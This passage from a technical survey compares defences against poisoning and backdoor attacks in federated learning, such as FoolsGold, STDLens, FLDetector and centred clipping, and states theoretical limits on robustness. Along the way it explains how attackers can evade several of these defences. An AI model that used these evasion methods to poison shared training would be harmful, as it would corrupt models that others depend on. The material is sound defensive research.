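The method worked well in experiments with ten participants, of whom zero to four planted a backdoor. Averaged over five image and text datasets, it wrongly flagged 1.4% of honest participants and missed 0% of attackers when participants' data were similar. When the data differed, it wrongly flagged 1.6% and missed 0.6%. Another method, which trains a neural network to recognise anomalous updates, wrongly flagged 23% and 25% of honest participants in the same two settings. On CIFAR-10 with dissimilar data, removing the flagged participants reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1.8% on average.

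The method also caught every attacker that limited the distance between its update and honest ones, with no false alarms. Such attackers can pass tests on parameters, but their models still responded differently to the server's examples.

However, these experiments don't show what would happen if attackers knew the defence and trained their models to reproduce an honest dissimilarity matrix. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model similar enough to escape detection would have a negligible backdoor. That doesn't follow from their measurements, because the server's examples don't contain the trigger, so a model could in principle treat them all normally and still respond to it.

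### FoolsGold

Density scores flag isolated participants, but an attacker can register any number of participants and keep their updates close together. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed FoolsGold to counter such Sybil attacks. Attackers with a shared goal should send more similar updates than honest participants do, so FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates are similar. It needs no estimate of how many participants are malicious.

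FoolsGold measures similarity by the angle between updates. Attackers can easily send updates of very different lengths, and the Euclidean distance between them is then large even if they point the same way. Changing the direction interferes with the attack itself. The weights come from these steps:

1. The server adds up all the updates each participant has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two of these sums. It can restrict the comparison to the parameters that most affect the model's output.
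3. For each participant, it records the highest similarity to anyone else. Call this v.
4. It reduces the similarity between a participant and anyone with a higher v, by multiplying it by the ratio of the lower v to the higher one. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. If an honest participant has a similarity of 0.8 to an attacker and less to everyone else, while the attacker has a similarity of 0.99 to an accomplice, the honest participant's figure falls to 0.65.
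5. Each participant's weight α is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all the weights by the largest, so at least one participant keeps a weight of 1.
6. The server replaces each α with ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5, setting negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With the usual settings, this turns any α below about 0.38 into 0 and any α above about 0.62 into 1.

The first step matters because training on small random batches makes even colluders' updates noisy. Suppose two attackers share a push of length 1 in each round, while each attacker's own random noise has length 3. In a model with many parameters, independent noise is nearly always almost at right angles to both the shared push and the other attacker's noise, so the similarity of their updates in a single round is about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Summed over 100 rounds, the shared push grows to 100 but the noise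 to about 30, which raises the similarity to about 0.92.

Fung and colleagues first showed how vulnerable plain averaging is. Ten honest participants each held the images of one digit, and attackers tried to make the model read 1s as 7s. One attacker succeeded on 35.9% of the 1s and two attackers on 96.2%, because only one honest participant had correctly labelled 1s.

FoolsGold largely prevented such attacks on datasets of digits, faces, intrusion records and product reviews. In the most extreme test, 990 Sybils attacked a system with ten honest participants and failed. More attackers make FoolsGold's task easier because each attacker's updates resemble those of more participants.

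Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the participants, even though Fung and colleagues configured it with the exact number of Sybils. It removes the updates furthest from the rest, which in these tests were often the honest ones. Honest participants held different digits, so their updates were scattered, while the Sybils' updates were close together.

### Three colluders among seven honest participants

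Density and similarity can lead to opposite conclusions. In this small example, seven honest participants send three-number updates that point in clearly different directions, and three colluders send nearly identical updates. The table gives each participant's local outlier factor with k = 2, its highest cosine similarity to any other participant, and the weight FoolsGold assigns it after this single round.

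| Update | Sender | Local outlier factor | Highest similarity | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | honest | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (−10, 10, 10) | honest | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (10, −10, 10) | honest | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (10, 10, −10) | honest | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (10, −10, −10) | honest | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| (−10, 10, −10) | honest | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| (−10, −10, 10) | honest | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
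| (−12, −12, −12) | colluder | 1.17 | 0.999 | 0 |
| (−12, −12, −13) | colluder | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0 |
| (−12, −13, −12) | colluder | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0 |

Each honest participant's two nearest neighbours are 20 away, and those neighbours' own nearest neighbours are also 20 away, so every honest score is exactly 1. Each colluder's two nearest neighbours are the other colluders, at a distance of 1 to 1.4. Those neighbours have equally close neighbours of their own, so the colluders also score about 1, and a threshold of 1.5 flags no one. FoolsGold gives the colluders no weight because their updates are almost parallel.

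The colluders pass the density test partly because k is smaller than the number of colluders. If they sent updates around (−40, −40, −40) instead, they would still pass with k = 2. With k = 3, each colluder's neighbours would include at least one distant honest participant, so the colluders' scores would rise to between 1.8 and 2.0 and the server would catch them.

But a larger k doesn't help with the updates in the table. The colluders' updates are about 22 away from the nearest honest updates, which are 20 away from one another. With k = 3, the colluders therefore score only about 1.04. With k = 5, the value Zhang and colleagues' rule gives for ten participants, they score about 0.95, lower than some honest participants. The density test works only when honest updates form a dense group, and here the only dense group consists of attackers. FoolsGold relies on the opposite condition, that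 honest updates point in different directions.

### Where FoolsGold fails

Fung and colleagues accept that FoolsGold can't tell a lone attacker from an honest participant, because a lone attacker has no accomplices to resemble. They recommend combining it with a defence that can handle a few attackers, such as Multi-Krum. In one test with a lone attacker, on the intrusion records, FoolsGold also penalised an honest participant as the attacker's supposed accomplice.

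FoolsGold has a more serious problem if honest participants have nearly identical data. Suppose nine honest participants have a similarity of 0.98 to one another, and a lone attacker has a similarity of 0.90 to each of them. Pardoning reduces the attacker's similarity to 0.83, so its α is 0.17, compared with 0.02 for each honest participant. After the last two steps, the attacker has a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0, so the attacker completely controls the round.

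The experimental evidence on similar data is mixed. Fung and colleagues had five Sybils attack ten honest participants and varied how much data the honest participants shared, up to the case where everyone drew from the same pool. The attack never succeeded on more than 1% of its targets. They attribute this to the noise from training on small batches, which keeps honest updates different from one another, while the mislabelled data still make the attackers' updates similar.

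That result doesn't measure how much honest work the server discarded, but Li and colleagues' experiment gives an indication, because its honest participants also drew from one pool. FoolsGold protected the attacked digit but reached only 51.2% on the digits that nobody attacked, compared with 92.5% without a defence. The exact figure is doubtful because those results contain inconsistencies, but the formula does predict an unnecessary loss of honest updates.

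Attackers who know about FoolsGold can also make themselves look different. Fung and colleagues describe two colluders who draw a random vector ζ, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts:

v₁ = a₁ + ζ and v₂ = a₂ − ζ

The two vectors have the same sum as a₁ and a₂, so the attack is as strong as before under equal weights. If both attackers want to send the same a, and ζ is perpendicular to a and three times as long, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to (1 − 9)/(1 + 9), or −0.8. If they reuse the same ζ in every round, the similarity stays at −0.8 however long the history is.

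This contradicts Fung and colleagues' claim that attackers who become less similar to each other also become less effective. However, the trick works only if both partners take part in the same round. It must also affect the parameters that the server compares, which is why Fung and colleagues suggest comparing only those that matter for the model's output.

FoolsGold also scales poorly with the number of participants. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, and that the server needs memory to store their updates. A hundred participants require 4,950 comparisons, while 10,000 require about 50 million.

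### STDLens: attackers who resemble their own earlier updates

An attacker's updates may also be unusually similar from one round to the next. *STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this similarity to protect models that detect objects in pictures. The same kind of signature revealed the VagueGAN attackers, but in *STDLens* it appeared in attacks that only falsify the labels in a participant's training pictures.

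In STDLens, the server first collects the output-layer part of each update over ten rounds, projects it onto the two directions of largest variance and divides the results into two clusters. Earlier defences then assumed that the smaller cluster was malicious. This can go wrong when the server picks only a few participants per round, because most of them may happen to be attackers. Chow and colleagues picked ten participants per round from 100, of whom 20 were malicious. Attackers would form a majority in about one round in 250 on average, and in one of the rounds shown in the paper, six of the ten were attackers.

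STDLens uses consistency over time to decide which cluster is malicious. In each cluster, the server measures the distance between each contribution and the same participant's previous one in that cluster, then averages these distances. It treats the cluster with the lower average as suspicious. The server puts participants who fall between the clusters on a watchlist and removes them only if this happens repeatedly.

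The attackers wanted the model to make mistakes about people. They relabelled people as potted plants, shrank the boxes marking where people are, or deleted people from the labels. The table shows the model's average precision for people, which measures how reliably it finds and locates them. Without an attack, this precision was 52.4%.

| Attack | Average precision without a defence | Average precision with STDLens |
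|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 38.2% | 52.2% |
| Wrong box | 18.1% | 52.2% |
| Deleted people | 37.6% | 52.3% |

STDLens found all 20 attackers within 20 to 30 rounds and removed no honest participants. Two older methods also found every attacker but removed many honest participants. With clustering alone, 95%, 71% and 53% of the removed participants were malicious for the three attacks. With a spectral test, the figures were 53%, 26% and 54%. At 26%, the server would have excluded about 57 of the 80 honest participants to remove the 20 attackers.

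STDLens also withstood several attempts at evasion. Some attackers behaved honestly in 5% to 15% of rounds, which put a few of their updates in the honest cluster. Their poisoned updates still looked unusually alike because the server measures consistency separately in each cluster. Other attackers poisoned only 60% or 80% of their data, or did not start until round 100. In every case, the model's average precision in detecting people stayed close to normal or recovered.

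This works only if honest participants' updates vary more from round to round than attackers' do. They did in these experiments, but Chow and colleagues divided the training pictures among participants at random, so no honest participant had unusual data. An honest participant with a few similar pictures might send similar updates every round and look like an attacker. Chow and colleagues also assumed that attackers can change only their training data. An attacker who controls their updates directly could add different noise each round, making the updates vary as much as those of honest participants.

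## Comparing a participant with its own past: FLDetector and the need for memory

An attack that is too small to detect in one round can still do a lot of harm if the attacker keeps repeating it. In the earlier example of 100 participants, ten attackers who each deviate by 1 shift the average in a single round by no more than chance does. After 100 rounds, they have moved the model by 10, while chance has typically moved it by only 1.

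By the same arithmetic, a server that keeps records can average each participant's updates over many rounds, which shrinks the noise but not the attacker's push. The table shows how well the server can then separate attackers from honest participants by flagging every average above the halfway point of 0.5.

| Rounds | Shift caused by attackers | Shift typical of chance | Spread of honest averages | Share of each group misclassified |
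|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 31% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | less than one in a million |

This works only if all honest participants have the same mean.

In real training the drift eventually stops, because honest updates pull the model back as it moves away from its optimum. If the loss at distance x from the optimum is μx²/2, the honest pull is μx, and the model settles where this pull equals the attackers' push, at x = 0.1/μ. That distance is 0.1 when the loss is steep (μ = 1) and 10 when it is nearly flat (μ = 0.01).

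### Rules without memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule without memory can rule out this kind of error. Their theorem covers every training method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the senders' names separately in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property, because they use only the current round and treat all senders alike. For any such method there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

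δσ²/μ

where δ is the fraction of attackers, σ² is the variance of honest updates and μ again measures how steep the loss is. More rounds don't remove this error.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose the model is a single number x and there are 100 participants.

- In situation A, nobody is malicious. Each participant reports the gradient μx with a probability of 96% and μx − 5 with a probability of 4%, perhaps because a few training examples are unusual. The average gradient is μx − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2/μ.
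- In situation B, 24 participants are malicious. The honest ones always report μx, so the best value of x is 0. In each round a few attackers report μx − 5, and they choose how many by the same random process as in situation A.

The server receives the same numbers in both situations. If μ = 0.01, the right answers are 20 and 0, so a method that ignores who sent what must be wrong by at least 10 in one of them.

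A server that remembers earlier rounds can tell the two situations apart. After 100 rounds in situation A, a typical participant has sent the unusual value about four times, and only about two of the 100 participants have never sent it. In situation B, the 24 attackers have sent it about 17 times each if they share the work equally, and the other 76 participants have never sent it. This comparison works only if the attackers are the same participants throughout. If a different set of participants can be malicious in every round, the situations look identical even to a server with perfect records, and Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the bound then applies to every method.

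### Momentum and centred clipping

The remedy is simple. Instead of its latest gradient g, each participant sends a running average of its gradients, known as its momentum:

new m = (1 − β)g + β × old m

With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last 10 rounds, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. In the 100-participant example, the standard deviation of honest updates falls from 1 to about 0.23 for β = 0.9 and to about 0.07 for β = 0.99. Attackers can ignore the instruction, but because honest updates now vary much less, malicious ones are harder to hide among them. To stay within one standard deviation of the honest mean when β = 0.99, attackers have to reduce their push from 1 to 0.07, and ten of them then shift the average by only 0.007 per round.

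Momentum adds the sender's past to a comparison that is otherwise global. The server needs no records of individual participants, because honest participants do the averaging. The drawback is that most of the gradients in a long average were computed on older versions of the model, so the proof combines longer memory with smaller training steps.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed an aggregation rule called centred clipping. The server subtracts the previous round's result v from each participant's vector, shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ, and adds the average of the differences to v. In the earlier example, nine participants send 1 and an attacker sends −509 to bring the average to −50. If v is 1 and τ is 2, the attacker's difference of −510 shrinks to −2, and the result is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

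Unlike the median or Krum, centred clipping lets rare honest updates influence the model. In one experiment without attackers, half of the training images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Krum and the median reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because the updates for rarer digits always looked like outliers. Centred clipping also learned the other digits.

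With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the error does go to zero as training continues. Ignoring constants, the average squared length of the gradient after T rounds is at most

√((σ²/T) × (1/n + δ))

With 100 participants and 10% attackers, the term in the last bracket is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so training needs about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as without attackers. The constants are large, though. The guarantee for centred clipping covers at most 10% attackers and allows a squared error of up to 4,000δ times the typical squared distance between honest updates, or 400 times when δ is 10%. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these figures.

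The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory's constants. With 25 participants training on CIFAR-10, momentum generally helped every aggregation rule tested. Centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even against Baruch and colleagues' attack, which uses small, repeated shifts. All participants drew their data from the same distribution, as the theory requires.

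### How FLDetector predicts an update

Momentum limits the damage attackers do but doesn't identify them. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses history to identify them. (This is a third group with a first author called Zhang, after those behind the benchmark and the local outlier factor method.) The server predicts what each participant should send next and treats the participant as suspicious if it repeatedly sends something else.

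The prediction starts from the participant's previous update and corrects it for the change in the model:

predicted update = previous update + H × (current model − previous model)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how fast the gradient changes as the model changes. For a model with a million parameters it would have a trillion entries, so the server approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that needs only the last few changes in the model and in the aggregated update. The server uses the same estimate for every participant.

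Suppose the model is a single number w, every honest participant's gradient is 2(w − 2), and the model has just moved from 5 to 4. H is then 2, and the correction is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2.

| Behaviour | Previous update | Prediction | Current update | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Starts reversing its gradient now | 6 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| Reversed its gradient in both rounds | −6 | −8 | −4 | 4 |
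| Added 3 to its gradient in both rounds | 9 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The last attacker is perfectly consistent because the constant it adds is also in the prediction. FLDetector therefore can't detect this constant, which momentum makes detectable.

Zhang and colleagues prove that malicious participants should have higher suspicion scores than honest ones in an untargeted attack, if everyone's data have the same distribution and the learning rate is small. But the proof assumes that the attacker's previous update was honest and that its current one is reversed, as in the second row. It therefore covers the start of an attack, but not an attacker who has been sending poisoned updates all along.

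The server divides each participant's distance by the total for the round and averages the result over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. It then tests whether the scores form more than one cluster using the gap statistic, which compares them with points scattered at random. If there is more than one, the server splits the participants into two clusters, removes the one with the higher scores and restarts the training.

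### FLDetector's results

The experiments had 100 participants on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting sorted by writer. In each case 28% were malicious. On FEMNIST, FLDetector found every attacker in all 16 combinations of attack and aggregation rule, while wrongly flagging between 0% and 20% of honest participants. The results on CIFAR-10 were more varied:

| Attack | Plain average: honest flagged | Plain average: attackers missed | Median: honest flagged | Median: attackers missed |
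|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, scaling attack | 11% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor split among attackers | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, small shifts (Baruch and colleagues) | 14% | 36% | 15% | 7% |

Detection works better with the median, probably because attackers can distort the estimate of H less. The median also limits the damage from attackers that FLDetector misses. Against the small-shift backdoor on CIFAR-10, FLDetector missed two of the 28 attackers, but after retraining the backdoor worked on only 1.8% of marked pictures, compared with 95.2% without detection. Under plain averaging on MNIST, FLDetector missed three of the 28 attackers who used the scaling attack, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time.

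Without the correction for the model's movement, the server compares each update with the previous one. Against the small-shift attack on FEMNIST with the median, this simpler version classified only 26% of participants correctly, while the full method made no mistakes. The simpler version flagged 69% of the honest participants and only 14% of the attackers, so the attackers' updates must have changed less from round to round than those of most honest participants. STDLens would have treated that stability as the sign of an attack. Depending on the attack, attackers' updates can therefore change more or less over time than honest ones.

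Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. Each one chooses the update that minimises

λ × (loss of the attack) + (1 − λ) × (distance from the predicted update)

A smaller λ gives more weight to hiding. In a test of the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, detection accuracy fell as λ fell, but the backdoor's success rate stayed low. This is evidence of a trade-off between hiding and effectiveness for that attack. Other attackers could avoid the trade-off because FLDetector bases its prediction on the participant's previous update. If an attacker starts with no bias and adds 0.01 every round, the bias adds at most 0.01 to the gap between each update and its prediction, but reaches 1 after 100 rounds.

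FLDetector also appears to flag many honest participants when nobody attacks. Zhang and colleagues reported detection errors only for runs with attackers. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tested FLDetector without attackers on five datasets, and it classified only 52% to 68% of participants correctly, which means it flagged 32% to 48% of them as malicious. The paper proposes a rival method, which scored at least 92% in the same test, so a neutral comparison would be better evidence. Still, a false alarm rate this high would make FLDetector hard to use where attacks are rare.

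### CustodianFL: checking history first

Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, designed CustodianFL to leave honest rounds alone. It has two stages:

1. The server compares each participant's model with the previous shared model and with the same participant's previous model. If every cosine similarity is at least 0.5, it accepts all the models.
2. If any similarity is lower, the server measures each model's Euclidean distance from the previous shared model and removes those whose distance exceeds the mean by more than half a standard deviation.

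The server normally compares only one layer of the model to save time. It can also give participants a cryptographic proof that it carried out the check correctly. In the tests, this proof took 33 to 100 seconds to produce and 3 milliseconds to verify.

With four attackers among ten participants, the first stage was right at least 93% of the time. The attacks were conspicuous, such as sending random weights or replacing the whole model. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a change can't turn a model that far unless it is at least 0.87 times as long as the model. If an attacker adds a small push every round, each push is far shorter than this, so the second stage never starts.

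When the second stage starts, it can remove many honest participants. Han and colleagues call it a "3σ rule", after the convention of flagging values three standard deviations from the mean, but a limit of half a standard deviation worked best in their experiments. With ten participants, a limit of three would never remove anyone, because no value in a group of ten can exceed the mean by more than 2.85 standard deviations. The lower limit catches large groups of attackers even though they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. But if the distances of honest models follow a normal curve and the first stage raises a false alarm, the second removes about 31% of the participants.

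Han and colleagues also offer a version for attackers who adapt to the defence. Attackers know the previous shared model, since the server sends it to everyone, and could use it to craft a model that passes. This version discards all stored models and uses Multi-Krum to estimate a reference from the current round. In their tests, it kept accuracy close to that of training without attackers. However, it has no memory, so the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to it.

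### STAR-FL: attackers who poison only some rounds

An attacker can also behave honestly most of the time. In the main experiments of *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026), attackers planted a backdoor by poisoning their data only in every third round. The server keeps a moving average of each participant's updates, using the same formula as momentum, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the current update. It then groups participants by this similarity and flags the smaller group.

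For example, suppose an attacker's honest updates point in the direction (1, 0) and its poisoned ones in the direction (0, 1). After a long series of honest rounds, a poisoned update changes the average (with β = 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and the cosine similarity between the update and this average is only 0.11. An honest participant would score 1, but so would an attacker who poisons every round, because its average would also point in the poisoned direction.

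STAR-FL therefore adds two other defences. One divides the round's updates into clusters and flags the cluster whose members are most alike, an approach similar to FoolsGold's. The other adds up the signs of the updates for each parameter and reverses the change to that parameter if too few participants agree on its direction. The paper is inconsistent about how the server combines the flags. According to the text, the server removes only updates that both analyses flag, but in the algorithm it removes updates that either one flags.

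The table shows how often the backdoor worked when 30% of the participants were malicious. RLR is an older defence that also relies on the signs of updates. On CIFAR-100, the attackers poisoned every round and enlarged their updates.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 77.5% | 52% |
| FoolsGold | 39.5% | 71.3% | 43% |
| RLR | 48.6% | 43.6% | 21% |
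| STAR-FL | 3.6% | 4.1% | 7% |

The protection lowered ordinary accuracy by two to six percentage points. It also weakened when participants held different data. In the most uneven setting, the backdoor worked 20% of the time on Fashion-MNIST.

It is hard to tell from these results how much history helps. With 10% malicious participants, the comparison with the past alone held the backdoor's success rate to 1.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 6.5% on CIFAR-10. The sign rule alone did better, with 1.3% and 4.7%, and all the parts together gave 2.3% and 3.2%. With 30% malicious participants, STAR-FL's large lead over RLR suggests that filtering helps, but Tabassum and Wu don't separate the contributions of history and clustering at this level. They also tested attackers who added noise, used several triggers and poisoned every round, and the backdoor worked no more than 4.3% of the time. Comparison with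 the past is much less able to detect such attackers, so the other two parts probably account for most of this result.

### Attackers with neither bias nor inconsistency

Momentum exposes a persistent bias, while FLDetector and STAR-FL's history check detect inconsistency between rounds. Attackers who avoid a persistent bias often become inconsistent, and vice versa. The next table applies this to the example of 100 participants, with ten attackers in each attacked round. An honest participant's average update over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the change in its update from one round to the next has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

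| Attack over 100 rounds | Total shift of the model | Attacker's own average | Extra jump between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten push by 1 every round | 10 | 1, or 10 standard deviations | none |
| The same ten push by 5 in two separate rounds | 1 | 0.1, or 1 standard deviation | 5, or 3.5 standard deviations |
| Ten new participants push by 1 every round | 10 | no history | no history |

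The averages do not reveal the brief attack, but it also moves the model no further than chance does. An attacker who wants to degrade a model gains little from it, though a backdoor may need only a few strong updates. Attackers who use new participants have the full effect and leave no history. They need 1,000 identities for 100 rounds, which may be feasible with fake accounts. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. CustodianFL also has no history for a newcomer and can compare the newcomer only with the shared model.

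Attackers can also switch between honest and malicious behaviour. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies how much switching a server can tolerate. Long memory is a problem in this setting because a recovered participant's momentum still contains errors from when it was faulty. A server could do without memory if honest participants reduced their noise by using more data in each round, but the required batch size grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, each participant would need 1,000 examples per round for a run of 1,000 rounds, or a million in total.

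Dorfman and colleagues get most of the benefit of large batches at a much lower price. In each round the server draws a random whole number J, which equals j with probability 1/2ʲ. Honest participants compute gradients from batches of 1, 2ᴶ⁻¹ and 2ᴶ examples, and the server aggregates each size separately with a robust rule. If gⱼ is the result for batches of 2ʲ examples, the server uses

g₀ + 2ᴶ × (g_J − g_(J−1))

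The factor 2ᴶ cancels the probability of drawing J, so on average the differences add up to the result for the largest allowed batch, which has about T examples. Since large batches are rare, the average computation per round grows only with the logarithm of T. Another filter guards against participants who switch while the server is collecting a large batch.

With this method, training converges almost as fast as with a fixed set of attackers if the set changes in no more than about √T of the T rounds, for example 100 out of 10,000. Beyond that, the guarantee gets worse in proportion to the number of changes. The result assumes that all participants draw on the same data. If they don't, a fixed attacker that pushes the model steadily in one direction can also escape detection, because an honest hospital with unusual patients does the same.

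## Honest participants with unusual data: when no difference can be assumed

If honest participants may hold any data at all, then in some rounds no rule can guarantee a good answer. Wu and Shi (2026) construct such a round in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*.

### Two outliers, one of them honest

In Wu and Shi's example, each participant reports a slope, such as how strongly demand for rental bikes depends on temperature. The server's task is to find the average slope of the honest participants. Suppose exactly three of ten participants are faulty, and the server has this number but not their identities.

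| Participants | Report | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0 | honest | honest |
| One | −a | honest | faulty |
| One | a | faulty | honest |
| Two | 0 | faulty | faulty |

Both cases have seven honest participants and three faulty ones. The honest average is −a/7 in case A and a/7 in case B. Each participant sends the same report in both cases, so a deterministic rule must give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 2a/7 apart, so any answer is wrong by at least a/7 in one of the cases. The safest answer is 0, which is wrong by a/7 in both. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still add up to at least 2a/7. Since a can be arbitrarily large, so can the error.

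More data can't help, because the proof already assumes that every honest participant reports its slope without sampling error. The honest outlier's true slope therefore differs from those of the other honest participants.

More rounds don't help either, because each participant can send the same report every round. A server with perfect memory then sees one participant who always sends −a and another who always sends a, and the total variation distance between the two cases is still zero. In the earlier example, the server could use memory to identify attackers because honest participants sent unusual values only occasionally, whereas here the honest outlier sends one every round.

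The server at least knows that some participant is faulty. If it knew only that *at most* three participants are faulty, the same reports could also come from ten honest participants with an average of 0, so the server couldn't even detect an attack.

Wu and Shi avoid the problem by assuming that all honest participants share one slope. Under this assumption, seven exact reports must agree, and 0 is the only value reported that many times, so both outliers are faulty.

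Honest participants may still differ in other ways, which lets an attacker influence training to some extent. Suppose the correct slope is 0, the current model is at 1, and two honest participants have loss curves of different steepness, so their gradients are 1 and 5. The server takes the median of these two gradients and a third value sent by an attacker. Any value the attacker sends between 1 and 5 becomes the median, so the median can be up to 2 away from the honest mean of 3.

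In Wu and Shi's remedy, each participant divides its gradient by the steepness of its own loss and subtracts the result from the current model. The honest participants then send 1 − 1/1 and 1 − 5/5, which are both 0, so the attacker can't move the median. The method is exact for quadratic losses. For other smooth losses, if the gradients and steepness are exact, the small remaining error is at most proportional to the square of the model's distance from the correct slope.

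### An error that training can't remove

Most real cases lie between complete agreement and unlimited difference. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the amount of difference with a number ζ², an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest participant's true gradient and the mean of all honest gradients. The bound holds for any current model. A participant's true gradient is the average over its whole data distribution, so ζ² doesn't include sampling noise.

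Let δ again be the fraction of malicious participants and μ the steepness of the loss. For every training method, there is a problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

δζ²/μ

and the squared length of the final gradient is at least a constant times δζ². The bound doesn't depend on how long training lasts or how many gradients the participants compute.

This bound resembles the earlier one for rules without memory, δσ²/μ, which the same three researchers proved. But σ² measures noise, which momentum averages away, while the differences between datasets that ζ² measures remain however many gradients a participant averages. With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the squared gradient falls to the order of δζ², so the bound can be improved only by a constant factor.

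The error in the ten-participant example can be larger if all three attackers exploit the ambiguity. Suppose four participants send 0, three send −a and three send a, and either group of three may be malicious. The two possible honest averages are −3a/7 and 3a/7, so any rule has an error of at least 3a/7 in one of the two cases. The square of this error is 0.75 times the variance of the honest reports. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that no rule can guarantee a ratio of squared error to variance below f/(n − 2f) for f attackers among n participants, which is also 0.75 for three attackers among ten.

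### Bucketing and nearest neighbour mixing

Many rules do much worse than this limit requires. If half of the honest participants send −1 and half send 1, the average is 0, but Krum and the median return −1 or 1. Karimireddy and colleagues exploit this weakness with an attack called mimic, in which all the attackers copy one honest participant's updates, giving that participant's data too much weight. A search for duplicates would find exact copies but couldn't identify the original, and attackers could evade it by adding a little noise.

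Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the server applies its usual rule. The server randomly assigns participants to small groups, averages the updates in each group and applies the rule only to these averages. If the groups in the example above are pairs, about half of the averages are 0, so the median is nearly always 0.

However, an attacker contaminates its whole group. Ten attackers among 100 participants can contaminate 10 of the 50 pairs, which raises the malicious share from 10% of participants to 20% of pairs. In general, groups of size s reduce the variance between honest inputs by a factor of s but may increase the malicious share by the same factor.

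The table shows accuracy on MNIST when participants held different digits. Some digits were much rarer than others in the runs without an attack. In the runs with the mimic attack, 5 of 25 participants were malicious. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
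| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helps the three weakest rules a lot, though Krum remains poor under attack. Centred clipping hardly needs bucketing. Plain averaging did best against the mimic attack but has no protection against cruder attacks.

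*Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing for its randomness, since an unlucky grouping can make the server's result worse. It proposes nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces every update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, counting itself. In Wu and Shi's example, n − f is seven, so the eight zeros stay at 0, a becomes a/7, and −a becomes −a/7. The aggregation rule then receives only values on or between the two possible honest averages. Combined with a rule such as Krum or the median, nearest neighbour mixing achieves the best possible order of error in every case, not only on average.

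### How many attackers training can tolerate

A finite bound such as ζ² on how much honest gradients differ may not exist, even for simple problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest participants who fit a line y = θx. One holds the point x = 1, y = 0 and has the gradient θ. The other holds x = 0, y = 1, and its gradient is always 0 because θ doesn't affect its prediction. Each gradient is θ/2 away from their mean, and this distance grows without limit as θ grows.

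They therefore allow the disagreement to grow with the mean honest gradient. Honest participants satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every model,

average squared distance from the mean gradient ≤ G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)²

G covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the mean gradient is zero, and B describes how quickly disagreement may grow away from that model. In the two-point example, the mean gradient is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

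If G is zero, all honest gradients vanish at the same model. This can happen when a model has enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once, which Karimireddy and colleagues consider realistic for large networks. They prove that training can then reach an optimum despite attackers, as long as B² × δ is small enough. Honest participants agree more and more as training goes on, so an attacker who keeps interfering eventually stands out. G cannot be zero if two honest participants give the same input different labels, since no model can fit both.

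When G isn't zero, Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any limit on the error unless the malicious fraction is below

1 / (2 + B²)

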